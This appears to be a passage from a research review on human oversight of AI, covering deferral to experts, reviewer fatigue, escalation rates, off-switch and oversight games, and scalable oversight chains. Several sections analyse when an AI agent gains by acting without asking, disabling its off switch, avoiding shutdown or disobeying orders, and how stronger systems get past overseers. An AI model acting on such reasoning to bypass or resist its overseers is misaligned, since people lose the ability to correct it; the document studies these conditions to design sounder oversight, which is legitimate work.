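Learning makes the choice harder, because the AI gets labels only for posts that people review, and only after those posts have waited in the queue. A common approach is to assume that reviewing an unfamiliar type is as valuable as it could plausibly be. Lykouris and Weng give an example where this fails. Text posts are long-lived and hard to classify, while videos are short-lived and usually harmful. The queue of text posts is always longer, so reviewers almost certainly never see a video, and the AI never learns to remove them. They instead prioritize one post at a time from a type that the AI cannot yet classify confidently. This delays other reviews slightly but improves the AI's decisions on every later post of that type.

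### Language models with congested experts

In October 2026, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, extended this approach to language models whose reliability is unknown at the start. In their tests, a model answers each question 20 times, and the number of matching answers serves as its confidence level. The system sends the question to an expert if the model's accuracy at that level is below

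1 − (cost of one more deferral / cost of a wrong answer)

The penalty for a deferral covers the expert's time and all the extra waiting it causes, so the threshold falls as the queue grows. In the tests, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for an expert review and 0.03 per round for each waiting question. Experts complete a review in 35% of rounds. For the last question of a session, these values give a threshold of 69% if the queue is empty, 35% if four questions are waiting and 9% if seven are. Without the waiting penalty, the threshold would always be 75%.

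The system has to learn the accuracy at each confidence level from the experts' answers. The proposed algorithm uses an estimate close to the lowest accuracy consistent with the evidence. If it used simple averages instead, it could start accepting everything at one level after a few lucky answers, and then never receive the labels that would correct the mistake. Saketos and colleagues prove that the cautious algorithm's total extra loss, compared with the best policy for the same queue, grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions if no accuracy is too close to a threshold, and roughly with the square root of that number otherwise.

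The tests also show why the system should not assume that a model's confidence is accurate. On a set of medical exam questions, one small model was wrong 21% of the time when all 20 of its answers to a question agreed. Treating agreement as accuracy on those questions led to 20 to 65 times the extra cost of the best learning version. The same method did fairly well on two sets of maths problems, where agreement was more informative.

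### A reviewer who tires

The experts in both models are always right, however many cases they have seen. An endogenous reviewer is one whose accuracy depends on the arrangement itself, for example on how many cases it sends them. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates such a reviewer, who has to approve risky actions by AI coding agents, such as deleting files or deploying software. The chance that the reviewer stops a dangerous action is

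r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − capacity))

where n is the number of actions the reviewer has seen so far. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer stops every dangerous action among the first 25, has a 50% chance at the 50th, and a 20% chance from the 65th onwards.

Turan chose 125 actions, including many hard cases, and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. The simulation counts the last two groups as dangerous. A language model helped score each action's risk, and actions that scored above a threshold went to the simulated reviewer.

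| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions getting through at that rate | Dangerous actions getting through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Because the reviewer gets tired, reviewing harmless actions uses up attention needed for later dangerous ones. A tireless reviewer would stop every dangerous action if everything were escalated.

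Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to human data, and says that the finding of a best rate below 100% follows directly from that curve. The labels are also one author's judgements. Three reviewers simulated by language models, each with a different attitude to risk, agreed only moderately with one another, and their majority verdict matched the author's label 74% of the time.

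### Deferral that allows for fatigue

Turan credits the idea of a tiring reviewer to FALCON, a method that Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) introduced two months earlier in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*. Turan's simulation applies one risk threshold to a whole session, whereas FALCON decides case by case whether to defer to the person, using the image and the number of cases the person has already judged. FALCON learns by trial and error to maximise correct decisions while keeping the person's share of the work within set limits.

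FALCON's simulated people first warm up and then tire. In one example, accuracy starts at 80%, peaks at 95% and then declines along an S-shaped curve towards 50%. Only cases sent to the person add to fatigue, and the person does not recover until the next session. Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four deferral methods that ignore fatigue, averaging accuracy over every possible division of the work between person and AI. On a standard set of images, FALCON beat the best of the four by 0.8 percentage points when people barely tired, 3.8 with normal fatigue and 5.0 with rapid fatigue.

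In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) present a method that learns how a person's accuracy usually changes during a session, rather than assuming a curve of known shape. It then updates its estimate using feedback on whether recent answers were right. They tested it on simulated people who followed the accuracy curves of three real image labellers, all of whom became less accurate. The method raised the team's accuracy by 0.9 to 3.3 points compared with one that ignored time. Replaying the labellers' real answers gave similar gains, although the smallest could be due to chance. Removing the feedback on recent answers lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points, so most of the gain came from learning the usual pattern.

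Both methods give the AI more of the work as the person tires. That makes sense when the AI is a competent substitute, but less so when the person's job is to stop the AI's dangerous actions. In that case, it may be better to hold an action until a rested person can review it.

### When escalating less is safer

A small example shows what Turan's result depends on. Suppose an AI agent proposes 100 actions, of which 22 are dangerous. Of these, 20 are among the 50 actions with the highest risk scores, and the other 2 are among the remaining 50. The reviewer has a capacity of 25 and tires according to Turan's formula. The table gives the expected number of dangerous actions that get through.

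| | Escalate the 50 riskiest | Escalate all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed in random order | 4.6 | 9.8 |
| Riskiest actions reviewed first | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| Risk scores no better than chance | 12.4 | 9.8 |
| One fully restorative break halfway, or two reviewers | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| Three such breaks, or four reviewers | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Fatigue as measured in mammography | 7.0 | 6.2 |

In the first row, escalating everything more than doubles the number of dangerous actions that get through. Only 2 of the low-risk actions are dangerous, but reviewing all the low-risk actions leaves the reviewer tired for many of the other 20 dangerous actions.

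Reviewing the riskiest actions first removes the problem, because the extra reviews then come last and cannot distract from more important ones. An organisation can do this when actions can wait, but not when an agent needs each answer before continuing. Order also affected Turan's results. If the dangerous actions had been spread evenly through the sequence, the formula predicts that about half of them would have got through under full escalation, so the reported 57% implies that they tended to come late.

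Escalating less also helps only if the risk scores are informative. If the scores are no better than chance, each extra review stops some danger that would otherwise get through, even when the reviewer is exhausted.

Breaks and extra staff raise the best escalation rate. One break or a second reviewer narrows the gap between the two policies, and with three breaks or four reviewers, escalating everything is best. These figures assume that a break restores the reviewer completely. The radiology study behind one of Mou and colleagues' simulations found only partial recovery after midday breaks, and less recovery towards the end of the week.

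The last row uses a decline observed in real people. Zhang and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists' recall, the share of cancers they found, fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive mammograms. If a reviewer's catch rate fell by the same amount in a straight line, escalating everything would be slightly safer than escalating less. Approving an agent's actions is a different job from reading mammograms, and people may tire faster when nearly every request is harmless. Still, the decline would have to be much steeper for escalating less to be safer.

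The table counts only missed dangers. It leaves out delays, the cost of review and false overrides, which would all weigh against escalating everything. Fatigue may also increase false overrides. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists in which the share of cancer-free mammograms they correctly cleared fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. A model in which fatigue lowers only the catch rate would leave out this kind of harm.

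The best escalation rate may therefore be below 100%, but this is far from certain, and Turan's 64% should not serve as a target. The benefit of adjusting to the reviewer's state is more robust. Mou and colleagues tested declining accuracy curves and also one in which the simulated person became steadily more accurate with practice. Their method still gained 0.9 points on that curve by sending the person more cases as their accuracy improved.

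### When volume grows faster than accuracy

A more accurate AI can produce more errors in total if people use it more. If an AI produces 1,000 outputs a week and 2% are wrong, it makes 20 errors a week. If the error rate halves but the number of outputs triples, it makes 30.

Suppose an AI produces 1,000 outputs a week, 2% of them with errors, and reviewers check them all and catch 60% of the errors. Of the 20 errors, 8 remain. Then the error rate halves to 1%, but output triples to 3,000 a week, so there are 30 errors. If reviewers can still check everything, 12 remain. If they have time to check only 1,000 outputs, they will see about 10 of the errors and catch 6, leaving 24. Three times as many errors then get through as before, even though the AI's error rate has halved and the reviewers are just as careful.

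The same arithmetic applies to queues. If a reviewer who can handle 20 cases an hour receives 13, each case takes about nine minutes on average, including the wait. If the AI's workload triples while its escalation rate halves, 19.5 cases arrive each hour and the average rises to two hours.

*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) studies review workload in institutions that accept submissions from anyone, such as patent offices, courts and scientific journals. Reviewers can be thorough only if the number of submissions multiplied by the time each one needs stays within their available hours. In December 2025 the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, a surge that the trade press linked to AI-assisted drafting. Naito also cites research on patent examiners whose promotions left them less time per application. They searched less and granted more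 patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid.

If the workload grows by a fixed percentage each year while capacity grows by a fixed amount, the workload eventually exceeds capacity. Extra staff only postpone that point. If the workload grows by 30% a year and capacity is otherwise constant, doubling the number of reviewers delays it by 2.6 years, and a permanent 95% cut in the workload delays it by only 11.4 years. Slowing the growth helps more, since halving the growth rate nearly doubles the time left. Naito therefore proposes capping how much work enters review and making submissions that take longer to review more costly for the submitter.

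Automated pre-screening also reduces reviewers' workload only once, unless it keeps improving as fast as the volume grows. Its value depends on whether it clears dangerous actions along with harmless ones. In the agent example, a filter that cleared 50 harmless actions and no dangerous ones would leave 2.9 dangers undetected, compared with 4.6 when it clears the two low-risk dangers. Naito objects that an AI used to check other AI output needs checking itself, at least where a person remains accountable for the result. Checking a random sample of what the filter clears takes far less time than reviewing everything, but it still uses some of the time the filter was meant to save.

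Naito's growth rates are assumptions, and the argument applies only where outsiders can increase the volume freely. A hospital that uses AI on its own patients largely controls how many cases its doctors have to review, so hiring may be enough to keep up.

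## AI systems that choose when to ask, and AI systems abler than their reviewers

In the models of deferral and workload, an organisation decides which cases a person sees. An AI agent that acts on its own may make that decision instead. Whether the agent gains by asking then depends on how it expects the person to respond, and the person's best response depends on when the agent tends to ask. Predicting the result requires game theory, the study of choices that depend on one another.

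### When an uncertain AI lets a person decide

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that can carry out an action at once, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, a person either allows the action or switches the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for the person, but it does not know how much the person would value the action. Switching off is worth 0.

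Suppose the robot estimates a 70% chance that the action is worth 10 to the person and a 30% chance that it is worth −15. Acting at once is worth 2.5 on average. A person who always judges correctly would allow the action only if it is good, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10, or 7. The difference of 4.5 is the expected harm the person prevents.

If the person makes the wrong choice 20% of the time, waiting is worth 4.7, which is still better than acting. Acting becomes better if the robot is more confident that the action is good.

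| Chance of harm, as the robot estimates it | Acting at once | Asking a perfect judge | Asking a person who errs 20% of the time | Human error rate at which asking stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.50 | 7.00 | 4.70 | 39% |
| 5% | 8.75 | 9.50 | 7.45 | 7% |
| 0% | 10.00 | 10.00 | 8.00 | 0% |

The last column follows from the cost condition in the basic account. If acting looks worthwhile on average and asking is free, the robot gains by asking when pqM > (1 − p)fV. Here M is 15, V is 10, and p is the robot's own estimate of the chance that its action is harmful. A robot that underestimates p will therefore bypass a reviewer who would have helped.

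Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derive a formula for a robot whose beliefs about the action's value follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

gain from waiting = σ² × responsiveness − |μ| × chance of being overruled

Responsiveness is how steeply, on average, the person's chance of allowing an action rises with the action's value. The second term is the loss the person's interventions would cause if they were unrelated to that value. When σ is zero, the robot is certain of the person's preferences and only the second term is left, so the robot has a reason to bypass anyone who might overrule it by mistake. This is sometimes sensible, as in the paper's example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch.

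*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a robot that learns from what the person communicates. If the person is not fully rational, the robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, however, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. More uncertainty than that made it defer more but accomplish less, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

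These results depend on the robot sharing the person's aims. They also assume the person's decision is the robot's only source of further information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, gather the information, and decide for itself.

Private information can also weaken an AI's incentive to ask. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that avoiding shutdown can be an AI's best choice even when it is helping a perfectly rational person. For example, if an AI has tested a software update but cannot share the results, a person may reasonably refuse a good update because it looks dangerous. More communication never lowers the best result the two can achieve together, but Garber and colleagues find that adding a limited channel can make the AI defer less often.

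### Orders from an imperfect person

Deferring to a person can also mean following their orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a person who gives a robot a series of orders and sometimes orders the wrong thing. The robot shares the person's aims but has to work out their preferences from the orders. The paper compares a robot that always obeys with one that does whatever seems best given its current estimate of those preferences.

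If the robot's model of the person is correct, acting on its best estimate of what the person wants is never worse on average than obeying. The two policies are identical if and only if the person never gives a wrong order. As the robot learns, it comes to obey only the right orders. The less reliable the person is, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, but the longer it takes to learn from that person's orders.

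A faulty model can reverse this result. Suppose an assistant books trains for someone who nearly always takes the cheapest ticket, and its model of their preferences includes only price and journey time. One day the person orders an expensive ticket because they need a step-free station. The assistant treats the order as a mistake and books the cheap one. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots that were missing some of the features people cared about disobeyed too often and could do worse than an obedient robot. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than an obedient robot.

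Milli and colleagues propose a test for whether a robot's model is missing features. One simple kind of learning robot should nearly always agree with an order when that order is its only evidence. The robot therefore obeys the first ten orders and checks whether it would have agreed with each one taken alone. If it often would have disagreed, its model is probably missing features, and it should keep obeying. In simulations, this check improved results when features were missing and did no harm otherwise.

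An AI's judgement that its overseer is mistaken is therefore least trustworthy when its model of the overseer is incomplete, which is also when the AI most needs correction.

### The Oversight Game

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the off-switch game from a single decision to a long task. At each step, an existing AI agent proposes an action. The AI side then chooses whether to act or ask, and at the same time a person chooses whether to trust or oversee.

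| | Person trusts | Person oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **AI acts** | Proposed action goes ahead | Proposed action goes ahead |
| **AI asks** | Proposed action goes ahead | Person can allow it, replace it or shut the system down |

In Overman and Bayati's model, review happens only if the AI asks and the person oversees. They deliberately give the person no way to stop an AI that acts without asking, to isolate the AI's incentive to ask.

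In the main version, both sides receive the same reward. It falls by a large amount for each unsafe action and by small amounts each time the AI asks or the person oversees. One of the experiments sets these costs at 50, 0.1 and 0.1. Suppose a proposed action has a 10% chance of being unsafe and a review always makes it safe. The expected rewards for that step are:

| | Person trusts | Person oversees |
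|---|---|---|
| **AI acts** | −5.0 | −5.1 |
| **AI asks** | −5.1 | −0.2 |

The best outcome is for the AI to ask and the person to oversee. But it is also an equilibrium for the AI to act without asking and the person to trust it, meaning that neither side can do better by changing its choice alone. Asking and overseeing both take effort, and neither helps unless the other side does its part. Raising the penalty for unsafe actions does not remove this second equilibrium.

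It is fragile, however, because in the example the AI does better by asking as soon as the person oversees more than 2% of the time. If both sides start by experimenting, they should therefore find the better outcome easily. The danger is greater when the person has stopped overseeing altogether, because the AI then has no reason to start asking.

### What the guarantee requires

According to the main theorem, if an AI benefits from switching from asking to acting in some situation, the switch cannot make the person worse off, provided that two conditions hold.

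One condition is that the game is a Markov potential game. Such a game has a single shared quantity, called the potential. Whenever one side changes its behaviour, the potential changes by the same amount as that side's expected reward. So if the AI gains by asking less, the potential rises. The person's expected reward is the potential plus a remainder that depends only on the AI's behaviour.

The other condition, which Overman and Bayati call the ask-burden assumption, is that this remainder does not fall when the AI asks less, meaning that the person gets no separate benefit from being asked. If both conditions hold, neither part of the person's reward can fall.

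A designer can satisfy both conditions by giving the two sides the same rewards, but then the guarantee is obvious, because whatever benefits one side benefits the other. The theorem is more useful as a design specification than as evidence about an existing agent, whose real incentives may be unknown.

Small differences in rewards can also add up over a long task. Overman and Bayati show that if each side's reward differs from a shared one by at most κ per step, a switch that benefits the AI can lower the person's total reward by up to 4κ/(1 − d), where d is the weight on the next step's reward relative to the current step's. With κ at 0.1 and d at 0.99, the limit is 40, nearly as large as the penalty for an unsafe action in the example.

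A further theorem shows that if the two sides can avoid unsafe actions entirely, one of the ways to do so has the lowest oversight cost, and neither side can lower that cost alone without giving up safety. So a good equilibrium exists, but the theorem does not show that the two sides will reach it.

### Two tests without human reviewers

In the first experiment, a simulated agent had learned an efficient route across a grid. The researchers then placed lava at three points on the route. The simulated overseer could recognise lava but did not know the way to the goal, so each intervention replaced the agent's move with a random safe one. During training, the rate of unsafe moves fell from about 15% to zero and the rate at which the two sides intervened fell from about half the time to 28.2%, while the agent still reached its goal.

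The second experiment used 144 scenarios in which an AI assistant operates tools such as email or a smart lock, and the user's instructions leave out something important. For example, the user may not say how long guests should have access to a house. Two copies of a language model with about 30 billion parameters played the AI and the person, and each learned separately from the shared reward. The researchers trained them on 114 scenarios and tested them on the other 30.

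| | Risky steps | Safe steps |
|---|---|---|
| AI asks | 99.4% | 3.9% |
| "Person" oversees | 99.8% | 2.7% |

The models had clearly learned when to coordinate. But the scenarios guaranteed a safe result whenever the AI asked and the other model oversaw, which assumes a catch rate of 100%. The experiment therefore did not test whether a reviewer would recognise a bad action, and Overman and Bayati leave tests with real people to future work.

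### When a request is not a warning

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives each side private information, which neither has in the Oversight Game. The AI knows whether its proposal is sound, and the person knows how much they value the possible results. Actions do not change later situations, which keeps the mathematics manageable, but both sides can still learn from one round to the next.

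In Tong's example, a warehouse robot proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. The robot's sensors show that a shelf bracket is failing, but the operator cannot see this. A safe grab is worth 430 to the operator and a hazardous one −840. The operator knows only that 30% of such proposals are hazardous, so the average value of a grab is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840, or 49.

An operator who treats the robot's request as routine will approve it, because the average payoff is positive. They will approve whenever the chance of a hazard is at most about 34%. Asking reduces the payoff by 100, so a robot that predicts approval does not ask, and it carries out a grab it has identified as hazardous.

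If the robot and the operator both understand that the robot asks only about hazardous proposals, the operator treats a request as a warning and stops the grab. The robot does not know whether this operator minds dropped loads, but asking is worthwhile if the chance that they do is above 100/840, or about 12%. This threshold does not depend on how rare hazards are. In the example the chance is 50%, and the shared understanding is worth an average of 96 per proposal.

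Requests lose this value if the robot makes too many of them. Suppose 5% of proposals are hazardous, and the robot asks about all of those and 20% of the safe ones. Only 21% of requests then concern a hazard, which is below the operator's threshold, so the operator should approve every request. The lenient alarm described earlier had the same weakness.

Over repeated rounds, the operator may learn about the hazard from accidents. The robot can also keep asking until the operator understands what a request means. Tong shows that repeated asking can be worthwhile even if the operator ignores the first request, provided the robot is somewhat more confident that the operator would object.

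The failure depends partly on the robot having only two options. If it could also cancel its own proposal, as in the off-switch game, it would do so in this example unless an operator who did not mind dropped loads would gain more than 840 from the grab. Tong's results are theoretical, so they do not show how often real operators treat warnings as routine.

### Reviewers weaker than the system

Even a person who takes every request seriously may be unable to judge it if the AI is more capable than they are. Methods that let weaker overseers supervise stronger systems are known as scalable oversight. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, model such supervision as a contest between an overseer and a system trying to get past it. They rate both sides with Elo scores, the system used in chess. The overseer's chance of success is

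1 / (1 + 10^((system's score − overseer's score)/400))

This gives 50% if the scores are equal and about 9% if the overseer is 400 points behind. Unlike sensitivity (d'), it depends directly on the opponent's ability.

Each AI model gets one score as an overseer and another as the system under oversight, and both depend on its general ability. Each score is flat below some minimum ability, because the model cannot do the task at all, then rises in a straight line until extra ability no longer helps, where it becomes flat again. Suppose an overseer's score rises by half a point for each point of general ability between 1,000 and 1,400, and is flat outside that range. Raising its general ability from 1,100 to 1,300 then adds 100 points to its score, but raising it from 1,400 to 1,600 adds nothing.

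Oversight becomes easier as AI improves if the overseers' line is steeper than that of the systems they oversee. Engels and colleagues found this pattern in three of their four games and the reverse in the fourth, in which overseers inspect computer code.

### A chain of overseers

If one overseer is too weak to supervise a system directly, a chain of overseers may help. A trusted AI model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted supervisor of the next. Every link has to succeed, so the chain's modelled chance of success is the product of the links' chances.

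Suppose the final system is 800 points above the first overseer in general ability, both lines rise one point for each point of general ability, and an overseer has a 400-point advantage over a system of equal general ability.

| Number of links | Chance that each link succeeds | Chance that the chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |

Adding links makes each step smaller and therefore safer, but also creates more opportunities to fail. Four links are best here, but the chain still fails two times in three. Engels and colleagues prove that a single link would be best if overseers had no advantage over systems of equal ability.

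Multiplying the chances treats the links as independent. If the same circumstances make every link succeed or fail together, the four-link chain could succeed as often as 76% of the time.

Engels and colleagues estimated the lines from four games. They also calculated how often oversight would succeed with the best number of links when the final system is 400 points more capable than the first overseer.

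| Game | Predicted success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the other games partly because its judge chooses between two answers, so a single judge who guessed would be right 50% of the time. Random play almost never wins the other games.

The Debate result has another weakness. As Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confirmation bias*, the questions did not get harder as the debaters became more capable. Better judges may have done well because they already knew more of the answers, which would not help them with questions beyond their knowledge.

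The predictions also go beyond the data. The general scores of the models tested ranged from 1,103 to 1,377, so no pair was 400 points apart. These models were available in early 2025, and the researchers prompted them to play the opposing side. A system that had such aims of its own might behave differently.

Every overseer in the study was an AI model. The study did not measure how people's oversight ability rises with their general ability, or where a person would fall on the scale. Using the 400-point figures to estimate how often a human reviewer would succeed is therefore an extrapolation.

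### Human judges and a model that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues tested people directly, using two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They chose questions that most participants could not answer from their own knowledge. They told participants that the AI was right most of the time but not always, and it was right 75% of the time.

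In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions, then questioned a language model and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, which is augmentation, but they did not achieve complementarity, because the model alone was right on 75%.

The paper's counts give a catch rate of 38%, since each participant faced one question that the model had got wrong and 72 of the 192 answered it correctly. Together with the overall accuracy, this implies a false override rate of about 18%. The catch rate is therefore 2.1 times the false override rate, below the break-even ratio of 3 for an AI with a 25% error rate.

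Even 38% overstates how well people found errors by questioning the model, because in 20 of the 72 conversations the model supported the right answer this time. In 40 others, participants exposed contradictions or worked out the answer from what they had learned.

With the payoffs in the off-switch example, a robot that expected such reviewers to have a 38% catch rate and an 18% false override rate would ask only if it put the chance of harm between about 24% and 47%. It would act without asking below that range and switch itself off above it.

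Half the participants also read arguments from the model for both possible answers. The arguments did not significantly improve their overall accuracy. In an exploratory analysis, these participants did better than the others when the model was wrong, which suggests that opposing arguments can make people defer to the model less.

### More research, more confidence

The second study gave people more time and outside sources. Its 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they gave an initial opinion, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received the model's suggestions about what to look up.

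The suggestions did not help. People who received them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who did not. Experts judged that only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction, so better suggestions might have worked.

After their research, participants in both groups were more confident in the model's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits one's existing beliefs. A wrong answer can contain many true statements, and participants may have become more confident in the conclusion each time they verified one. Participants who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer showed the same pattern.

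A separate group of ten people did the same research without seeing any AI answers and were also right 73% of the time. Two of them scored higher than all 106 people who had seen the model's answers, and two did very badly. The group is too small for a firm comparison, and the researchers did not assign people to it at random, but its results don't suggest that seeing the AI's answer helped people who had time to do their own research.

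In an earlier, more encouraging experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), people working with a language model did better than either the model or people alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that participants answered factual questions less accurately when they exchanged more than one message with the model. The successful participants may have given their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. That strategy helps only when people know answers that the model gets wrong, so its benefit should shrink as models become more accurate.

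## How well the predictions match measured teams

An organisation usually wants to forecast how oversight will work before anyone has tried it in that workplace. Researchers have tested most of the models only on easier predictions than this.

### From fitting old data to predicting a new setting

The easiest test of a model is whether it fits data its builders have already seen. Predicting an arrangement they left out is harder, even if the task and the people stay the same. Predicting a new setting, with a different task, different people or a different AI, is harder still.

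Many statistical models fit their own data well. For example, the model in which radiologists neglect shared evidence fitted their judgements far better than its rivals, but that doesn't show that the same weights would hold in another hospital. Li, Lu and Yin's model of trust also predicted the behaviour of workers outside its training data, though the task and the AI were the same.

Fewer models have predicted the results of arrangements outside the data used to build them. The method of Agarwal and colleagues did so accurately in the fact-checking experiment. Douer and Meyer's formulas predicted how much students would contribute without being fitted to the students' decisions, and were badly wrong only for weak students with a strong machine.

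In a related test, *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (2024) reports that a model of human behaviour learned in one experiment predicted what people did in a later one with 73% accuracy, across several designs of AI partner. However, forecasting oversight requires predicting the team's results, and errors about individual actions may cancel out in the team's average result or all bias it in the same direction.

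To test predictions in new settings, *General Social Agents* (2025) proposes that researchers define a whole family of settings in advance, draw some at random and randomly assign people to them. They then compare how well two models predict what people do. The average difference between the models is evidence about the whole family, including settings nobody has tried. For oversight, the family might combine ten tasks, four AI error rates and three screen designs, for 120 settings in total. Testing 30 of them with a few dozen reviewers each would give better evidence about an untried combination than testing one with a thousand reviewers, because a model that predicts well in one setting may predict badly in another. The result would still not extend to a task outside those ten. The oversight models described so far have not been tested this way.

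A crude model fitted to one task can predict results on another badly. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) discusses experiments on hotel reviews and bird images that shared a design, a screen layout, a pool of participants and an AI accuracy of 73%. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. If we assume they switched to the AI's answer in a fixed share of disagreements, that share must have been 78%. For bird images, where people alone were right 81% of the time, the same share predicts 75% accuracy with the AI, but the measured accuracy was 90%.

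### What hundreds of experiments found

The broadest evidence comes from *AutoAnalysis*, a meta-analysis that Vaccaro and colleagues released in October 2026. It pools 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. Each effect size is a Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores, measured in standard deviations and corrected for small samples.

On average, people with AI did better than people alone (augmentation), with a pooled g of 0.53 (95% interval 0.45 to 0.61). If scores follow a normal curve, about 70% of people with AI would beat the average person without it. Only 171 effect sizes, from 54 experiments, allow a comparison between the team and the better of the human alone and the AI alone. In that comparison the teams did worse on average, with a pooled g of −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18), so they did not achieve complementarity.

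Augmentation was larger in experiments where the AI alone outperformed the human alone, which happened mostly in tasks where people chose among fixed options. It was also larger when the AI explained its answers, and smaller for crowdworkers than for other participants. Experiments that divided the work, for instance by giving people and the AI different subtasks, had more augmentation and better results compared with the stronger party. These comparisons are exploratory. The researchers examined one feature of the experiments at a time, so an apparent effect of one feature may be due to something else about the experiments that had it. They also did not correct for the number of comparisons.

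Results also varied widely between experiments, and more than 90% of the variation in both sets of effect sizes reflected real differences rather than chance. If the 54 experiments carried equal weight, the confidence interval would imply a standard deviation between them of about 0.6. By that rough estimate, between a quarter and a third of the experiments would have achieved complementarity, even though the average is clearly negative.

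Two statistical problems affect the averages. Smaller experiments reported larger augmentation effects, which can happen when journals favour positive results. But a standard correction for missing studies left the estimate unchanged. The comparison with the better party is biased in the other direction, against the team, because the higher of two noisy scores is probably slightly inflated by luck. Leaving out eight outlying experiments reduced the loss from −0.35 to −0.20.

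AI agents did almost all the work of the meta-analysis. They screened 15,495 records, read 2,403 papers in full and extracted the numbers from the 420 they kept. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. An AI auditor from a different model family agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions made after full reading, and found no wrong mean, standard deviation or sample size in 30 papers. Because that sample was small, up to about 10% of the papers could still contain such an error. The auditor may also miss the agents' errors because it is prone to the same ones, which is another example of error dependence.

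### What the models would have predicted

The 2024 analysis covered earlier experiments, with 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Most of the AI systems were not generative, but the pattern was similar. On average, human-AI teams did better than humans alone (effect size 0.64) but worse than whichever of the human or the AI did better alone (−0.23).

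Its most useful result for testing models is that the team beat both the human and the AI when the human was better alone (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI when the AI was better alone (g = −0.54). The table compares this result with what several models imply about how the team performs relative to the better party.

| Model of the person | Human better alone | AI better alone |
|---|---|---|
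| Combines both answers perfectly | No loss | No loss |
| Follows the AI in a fixed share of disagreements | Loss | Loss |
| Neglects overlap, gives the AI full weight | Loss | Loss |
| Neglects overlap, gives the AI a quarter of its weight | Gain | Loss |
| **Measured average, 2024** | **Gain** | **Loss** |

The rows on overlap use AI precisions of 0.3 and 1.3 and the earlier example, in which the person already has about two thirds of the AI's clues. Only a person who makes both mistakes matches the signs of the measured gains and losses. This is weak confirmation, because a smaller overlap would also produce a gain when the human is better. The losses do rule out perfect combination as a description of the average team, and the gains rule out fixed reliance.

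Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi's model can fit either a positive or a negative effect of teaming, because the effect depends on whether people rely on the AI in the right cases. This makes the model hard to refute and of little use for forecasting until someone measures which cases people rely on the AI in.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. The bird image and hotel review tasks fit this explanation. Assuming human and AI errors were independent, people reached the right answer in about 86% of the bird disagreements where either the person or the AI was right, compared with 60% for hotel reviews. Always siding with the AI would have been right in 69% of those hotel review disagreements.

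*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which human-AI teams did worse than the AI alone. The 240 participants each judged the prices in 16 used-car listings with an AI that was right on 75% of them. Overrides corrected the AI on 9.7% of all trials and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one on 20.8%. The catch rate q was therefore 39% and the false override rate f was 28%. Their ratio was 1.4, below the 3 required to break even. The teams were wrong on 36% of trials, compared with 25% for the AI alone.

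Some participants also saw the AI's separate assessments of the photos and the specifications, written explanations, or both. Accuracy rose from 62% with the plainest display to 67% with the fullest, but the catch rate fell from 44% to 35%. In signal detection terms, d' rose from 0.31 to 0.38 and the criterion from 0.46 to 0.75, so the fullest display mainly made people readier to accept the AI's answer. With d' this low, the detection model implies that they should almost never have overridden it.

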